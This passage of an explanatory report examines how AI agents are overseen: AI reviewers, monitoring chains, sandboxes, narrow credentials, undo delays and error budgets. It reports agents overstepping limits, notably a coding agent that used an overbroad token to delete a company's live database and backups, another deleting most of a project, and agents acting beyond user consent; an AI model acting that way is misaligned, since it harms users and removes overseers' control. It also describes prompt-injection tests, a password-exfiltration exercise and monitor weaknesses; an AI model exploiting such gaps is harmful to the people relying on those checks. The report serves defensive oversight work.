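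Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against malicious instructions hidden in material they would read, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so the reviewer can have contributed little. Review had a clearer effect for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's Auto-review, which suggests that review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the figure.

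### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

AI companies also use AI reviewers to monitor their own staff's agents. In March 2026, the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand described a system at OpenAI that reviewed coding sessions after they ended. The monitor read the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, and people saw only the interactions that looked problematic. Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, mostly in custom or local setups. That could still mean almost 1,000 sessions in every million, and sessions in custom setups may be more unusual than the rest.

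In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a monitor that follows a long task and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume the task after a false alarm. Because this monitor checks the sequence of actions as well as each action, it is better suited to catching the cumulative violations that Hossain and colleagues studied.

OpenAI built new safeguards after staff using a new long-running model encountered unwanted behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed. It then tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of these incidents. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, these incidents had prompted the safeguards, so the replay could not test how well they would detect new kinds of unwanted behaviour. The model also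 did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

By October, OpenAI had several layers of automated monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four, followed by a human response:

- activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity;
- a model that acts as a reviewer;
- an investigative agent;
- an automated investigation.

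A chain like this can greatly reduce what people have to read. Suppose a million harmless sessions and ten serious ones pass through four layers, each of which discards 90% of the harmless sessions it receives and keeps 95% of the serious ones. People would then get about 100 harmless sessions and eight serious ones. The chain would lose two serious sessions even though every layer looked accurate. A company should therefore test the whole chain by planting serious cases at the beginning and counting how many reach a person, because the first layer's detection rate alone would be misleadingly high.

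Reviewers that read an agent's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being informative. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model's safety report describes a substantial decline in how well others can monitor its written reasoning. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem by ignoring the reasoning. But it could miss a harmless-looking action whose harmful purpose the reasoning would have revealed, so Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

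### Does the problem only move up a level?

An AI reviewer is another system that someone has to oversee. If people can't keep up with the agents, they may not be able to tell whether the reviewer is working correctly either.

The agent and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the two models that users could choose as the agent. The misses over consent illustrate the risk, because the agent went further than the user had authorised and the classifier then wrongly concluded that the user had given permission. Anthropic's figures don't show whether a classifier built on an unrelated model would have done better.

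The reviewer's failures are also rare and hard to notice. At the March error rates, it would clear about 99,600 of the 100,000 daily actions in the example, and fewer than two of those would be dangerous. Someone reading cleared actions at random would have to read about 59,000, on average, to find a dangerous one. A fault in the reviewer can affect many users at once because the main part of the classifier's instructions is the same for everyone, whereas a careless person affects only the cases they handle.

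People see fewer and less typical cases. In auto mode, they review cases mainly after the agent and the classifier have disagreed several times. These cases reveal little about the more dangerous situation in which both agree and are wrong. They may also mislead reviewers. Three denials in a row look like strong evidence of danger, but if the agent made three similar attempts, the classifier may have repeated one mistake.

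These are good reasons not to leave an AI reviewer unsupervised, but overseeing it is a different job from approving actions. A person who decides that agents may never send customer records outside the company has settled thousands of future cases, much as one response can cover many disturbances in Ashby's tables. Auto mode has more than twenty such rules by default, and users can change them. In some categories, including sending code or passwords outside the company, the classifier is supposed to refuse even if the user asks, so a user who wants the action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. People can keep up with this kind of oversight if they have some way to find out when a rule or the reviewer is wrong.

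### Adding an independent reviewer

One remedy is a second reviewer that can also block actions. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each misses a share m of dangerous actions, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions (m = 17%), both miss 2.9% of them when their misses are unrelated, 9.9% when the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.5, and 17% when they always miss the same ones. Adding the second reviewer could also raise false alarms in the example from 400 a day to almost 800, if both reviewers have the same false-alarm rate and rarely flag the same harmless action.

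Auto mode uses two checks to reduce cost and false alarms. They do not provide this kind of protection, because they receive the same input apart from the final instruction, and an action goes ahead if either one clears it.

Using a model from another developer might make the reviewers' errors less alike, but it won't help if both lack the same information. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, three judges all did little better than chance without the source material. The improvement after Apollo's tests also came mainly from extra context. A second reviewer may be more useful if it reads something different, such as the agent's reasoning or the actual state of the database after the action.

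Independence between reviewers is also not enough. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' errors were almost unrelated to the classifier's, but the testers still added very little as a second check. High agreement between two reviewers is not reassuring either because, as Jarmak points out, two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time.

### Testing with planted cases

An organisation can measure the reviewer's misses directly by giving it dangerous cases with known answers. If the reviewer catches all of 300 planted cases, the organisation can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like them. The cases have to be different from one another. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios, so the true success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%.

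Planted cases also need to look like ordinary work. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the issues with fixed evaluations, so a good score on planted cases can overstate how safe the agents are in normal use. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July 2026.

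### Auditing what the reviewer cleared

To find dangers that nobody planted, people have to sample the actions that the AI reviewer cleared. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead suggests sampling equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, such as 40 of each, and weighting the results by how common each kind is. With 40 defects, one miss changes the rate by 2.5 points.

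This approach requires some idea of where the defects are. Auto mode's two checks offer a clue, because an action that the fast check flagged and the slower one cleared is more suspicious than one that the fast check cleared. If the March error rates applied to the 100,000 daily actions, the cleared actions would divide as follows:

| How the action was cleared | Actions a day | Dangerous ones | Actions to read to expect one miss |
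|---|---|---|---|
| By the fast check | 91,500 | 0.7 | 139,000 |
| By the slower check, after a flag | 8,100 | 1.0 | 7,800 |

About 60% of the misses would be among 8% of the cleared actions. A team that could read 200 actions a day would expect to find a miss every 39 days if it read only from that 8%, compared with every 293 days if it read cleared actions at random. It should still read some of the other 92%, which would contain the remaining 40% of the misses. It should also read some actions that never went to the classifier, such as edits inside the project, because mistakes there won't appear in the classifier's records.

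Another way to find misses is to look for signs of trouble that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement. Researchers at OpenAI had models read real conversations and look for user reactions that suggested the assistant had failed, including cases where the user did not realise it had. For example, a user who keeps repeating a request may be responding to a mistake that no monitor flagged. This could direct auditors to failures that nobody had anticipated, but it requires a user who is present to react, and there often isn't one when agents run overnight.

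## Limiting what agents can do and making actions reversible

An organisation can also reduce what its reviewers, human or AI, have to judge. They don't need to watch for an agent deleting a database it can't reach, and a missed deletion does much less harm if someone can restore the data. Limiting what an agent can do is a form of attenuation, while undo and backups are a form of buffering, which Ashby's law represents as the constant K.

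### A deletion in nine seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command deleted both the database and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Even an attentive reviewer could hardly have intervened after the agent sent the command.

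Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, explained the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with too much access. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested by software took effect at once.

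Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, as described in its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). A token that did not cover the live database would have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither safeguard depends on anyone recognising a bad decision in time.

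### What limits save and what they cost

Each kind of limit removes different cases from the reviewer's work:

| Limit | What reviewers no longer have to judge | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Actions on systems the credential doesn't cover | Someone has to issue and update many credentials, and work stops when one is too narrow |
| Sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent runs | Changes to outside files and connections to unapproved addresses | Some legitimate programs fail inside it |
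| Forbidden actions | Anything on the list | Rare legitimate uses need another route, and the list needs updating |
| Spending and rate limits | Runaway loops and very large totals | They can cut off useful work |
| Isolated groups of agents | Most interactions between agents | Agents in different groups can't easily share information |

Sandboxes have the clearest evidence of reducing review. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after the company added a sandbox. The sandboxed agent could read files and change those in its workspace, but had no network access by default. In the earlier queueing example, an 84% cut would reduce 40 cases an hour to 6.4. One reviewer could then handle them with an average wait of three minutes, provided the remaining cases took no longer to review than before.

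A sandbox can also stop harmful actions that a reviewer would approve. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that contained instructions to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes would have no basis for flagging this, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the network connection would have prevented the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

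Sandboxes need exceptions, and each exception weakens them. One of Anthropic's products had to connect to the company's own servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on the same servers. Anthropic now also checks which account each request uses. Isolation also made monitoring harder, because customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the sealed machine and administrators had to rely on logs afterwards.

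Narrow credentials work best when the agent never holds the powerful ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a version of Claude Code that receives only a limited credential. A separate program checks each request before attaching the real credential. For example, it checks that the agent is changing only the agreed branch of the code.

It is hard to list every action an agent should be forbidden to take. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of file misuse, and in 77 of them, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands. An agent that could not delete a file with a built-in tool could still delete it with a shell command. A limit set in the file system itself applies whichever tool the agent uses.

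Spending limits can stop a fault that nobody has noticed. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit, no rule for when to stop and no live monitoring of costs. Rate limits give people more time to respond to a fault. Knight Capital's faulty software sent about 1,500 orders a second, so a limit of 15 a second would have spread the first minute's orders over 100 minutes. But a busy broker may need to send orders faster than that, so a useful limit might have to be much looser.

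The evidence for enforcing such limits automatically comes mainly from simulations. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, the agent never broke a hard limit when the rules were exact. That result is almost guaranteed by the design, since software that always enforces a correct rule allows no violations. Violations occurred when Besanson introduced errors into the rules and their enforcement. Slowing the agent down reduced breaches of a softer limit by 89.5% compared with a system that only enforced written rules.

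### Keeping a fault within one group

Agents can pass errors to each other through messages and shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

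Telukunta and colleagues measure this kind of spread by k, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If k is below 1, one failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures, including the first, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, a fault can keep spreading until no unaffected agents remain.

Isolating agents from one another limits the damage a fault can do, even if nobody knows k. If a company divides 100 agents into ten groups of ten that share nothing, a fault that starts in one group can reach at most ten agents, and the number of pairs that could interact falls from 4,950 to 450. However, agents often need to share information to be useful. The agents in AI Village, for example, had to share files because they were planning the same event.

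Separate groups can still fail together if they use the same model or supplier. Even different models make similar mistakes. In a study of more than 350 models cited by Reid and colleagues, two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Isolation is still largely a proposal. None of the 22 agent-management tools that Telukunta and colleagues examined fully covered interactions between agents, and only three partially covered them.

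### Limits that users remove

When limits are strict, users may turn them off. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked legitimate work such as running tests, and that repeated requests to leave the sandbox pushed users to switch it off. One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Settings data show that very broad permissions have become common. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can delete files or send data. It is unclear whether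 these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users who gave blanket permission was somewhere between 24% and 48%.

Some of these users may work in a sandbox or on projects with nothing valuable to lose. But the figures suggest that many people who try to write a narrow rule write one that restricts very little. A company can prevent this by setting the outer limits centrally, though it then has to respond quickly when those limits block real work.

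### Staging, undo and delay

Buffering lets an agent act before anyone has judged the action. One form is staged release, in which a change first reaches a small share of cases. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 decisions an hour, and a new version handles 1% of them. A fault that affects one decision in 50 would cause two errors an hour instead of 200. But a fault that affects one in 10,000 would appear about once every 100 hours, so the company might release the new version widely before noticing the fault.

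Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10. With YoloFS, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them.

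YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. The tasks were small, and the test did not measure whether real users would reject the three bad sets of changes. Users could also come to review all the changes at the end as habitually as they answer prompts.

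A delay protects data only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends. Railway's 48 hours would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because its service stopped working. They would not have saved the table in the earlier retailer example, because the accounts department reads it once a quarter. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that someone may have had good reason to delete.

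Some harms cannot be undone. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues studied. Changing a leaked password limits the damage, but a leaked medical record has no similar remedy. Of the reports in which the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent harm, though people may be more likely to report serious losses. Restoring a database also does not recall the emails an agent sent while the data were wrong.

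For such actions, the protection has to come before the action takes effect, through a ban, an approval or a delay. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues for erring towards restriction, because a person can later release a legitimate action that the system blocked, but cannot recover stolen data. Erring towards restriction is usually right for payments and disclosures, but not where waiting causes the damage, as with the hacked server mentioned earlier.

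### Approving plans and policies

People can also decide on larger units of work, such as whole plans. Reviewing one plan may replace dozens of permission prompts, and users seem more willing to challenge plans, since they reject 39% of them. It also makes sense to check plans early. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agents that planned, carried out and criticised work in sequence. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors.

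Approving a plan is safe only if something checks that the agent follows it. The reviewer also needs to understand the plan's consequences, which was the difficulty with the retailer's table.

A policy covers even more cases. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that teams running computer networks already grant autonomy in stages, through access controls, approvals, fixed times for changes and gradual release. It proposes setting, for each level of autonomy, which tools an agent may use, what evidence it must provide and how much it may spend. Reviewers then decide when an agent moves between levels.

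### Random audits and error budgets

Random audits check completed work instead of holding it for approval. They suit reversible actions, because an auditor who finds a mistake can often still correct it. As with planted cases, finding no mistakes in 300 random actions would suggest an error rate below 1%. Checking those actions takes 20 hours at four minutes each. An agent that makes 50,000 decisions a month could still be making almost 500 mistakes a month.

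An error budget turns the number of mistakes into a limit on the agent's freedom. The idea comes from engineers who keep large online services running, and Telukunta and colleagues propose extending it to agents' decisions:

B = (1 − target) × decisions

If the target is 99.9% correct decisions and the agent makes 50,000 decisions a month, the number of mistakes allowed that month, B, is 0.001 × 50,000, or 50. The agent might work alone while more than 25 of these remain, need approval for purchases once 25 or fewer remain, and lose access to its riskier tools when none remain. Telukunta and colleagues did not test whether this prevents harm.

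If people had to review all 50,000 decisions once the budget was used up, at four minutes each, the company would need about 20 full-time reviewers. It would be better to reduce what the agent does than to send all its work for approval.

Mistakes also count against the budget only if someone finds them, so a poorly monitored agent would be given more freedom. Audits can help, but their estimates are imprecise. If a random audit of 1,000 of the 50,000 decisions found two mistakes, the best estimate would be 100 mistakes in total. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360, so the company couldn't tell whether the agent had exceeded its budget of 50.

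The formula also counts a deleted database and a misspelt email as one mistake each. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tests an alternative that prices each action by how much worse it could turn out than a safe default. The agent may act only while a financial reserve covers the price. The required reserve varied 22-fold across four test environments and was larger where the most serious actions were harder to reverse. Under such a scheme, adding an undo function could let an agent do more, though someone would still have to estimate the losses correctly.

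*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a formula for scoring plans that also counts human attention. The score is a plan's expected value minus weighted penalties for computing, expected failures and the time people spend on the plan. A company that used it would have to count the reviewer's time as a drawback of autonomy, but the score would depend on weights the company chose itself.

### Does competition loosen the limits?

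Companies have a strong reason to relax limits, because agents are more useful when they have more autonomy. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more active to begin with. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in more than 40% after 750 sessions.

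If a competitor gains from looser limits and nothing goes wrong for a year, a cautious company may find its own limits hard to defend. A company that loosens its limits may also bear only part of the harm. When PocketOS lost its database, the outage also affected the car rental firms that relied on it.

But reliable limits can also allow wider use. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more broadly than one that can change it, and that a secure sandbox lets an agent run unattended. A company with good limits may therefore gain more from autonomy than one that must watch every step. Anthropic also estimated that 80% of agents' actions on its public interface came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, so some protection is already compatible with widespread use.

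Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether buyers can tell good limits from bad ones. A customer can test whether a deletion is reversible, but can't easily see how much access a supplier's credentials give. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends requiring more reliability as agents gain autonomy, and using reliability measurements when deciding whether to deploy them. If customers or regulators insisted on this, a company would have to show that its agents were reliable before it could profit from loosening their limits.
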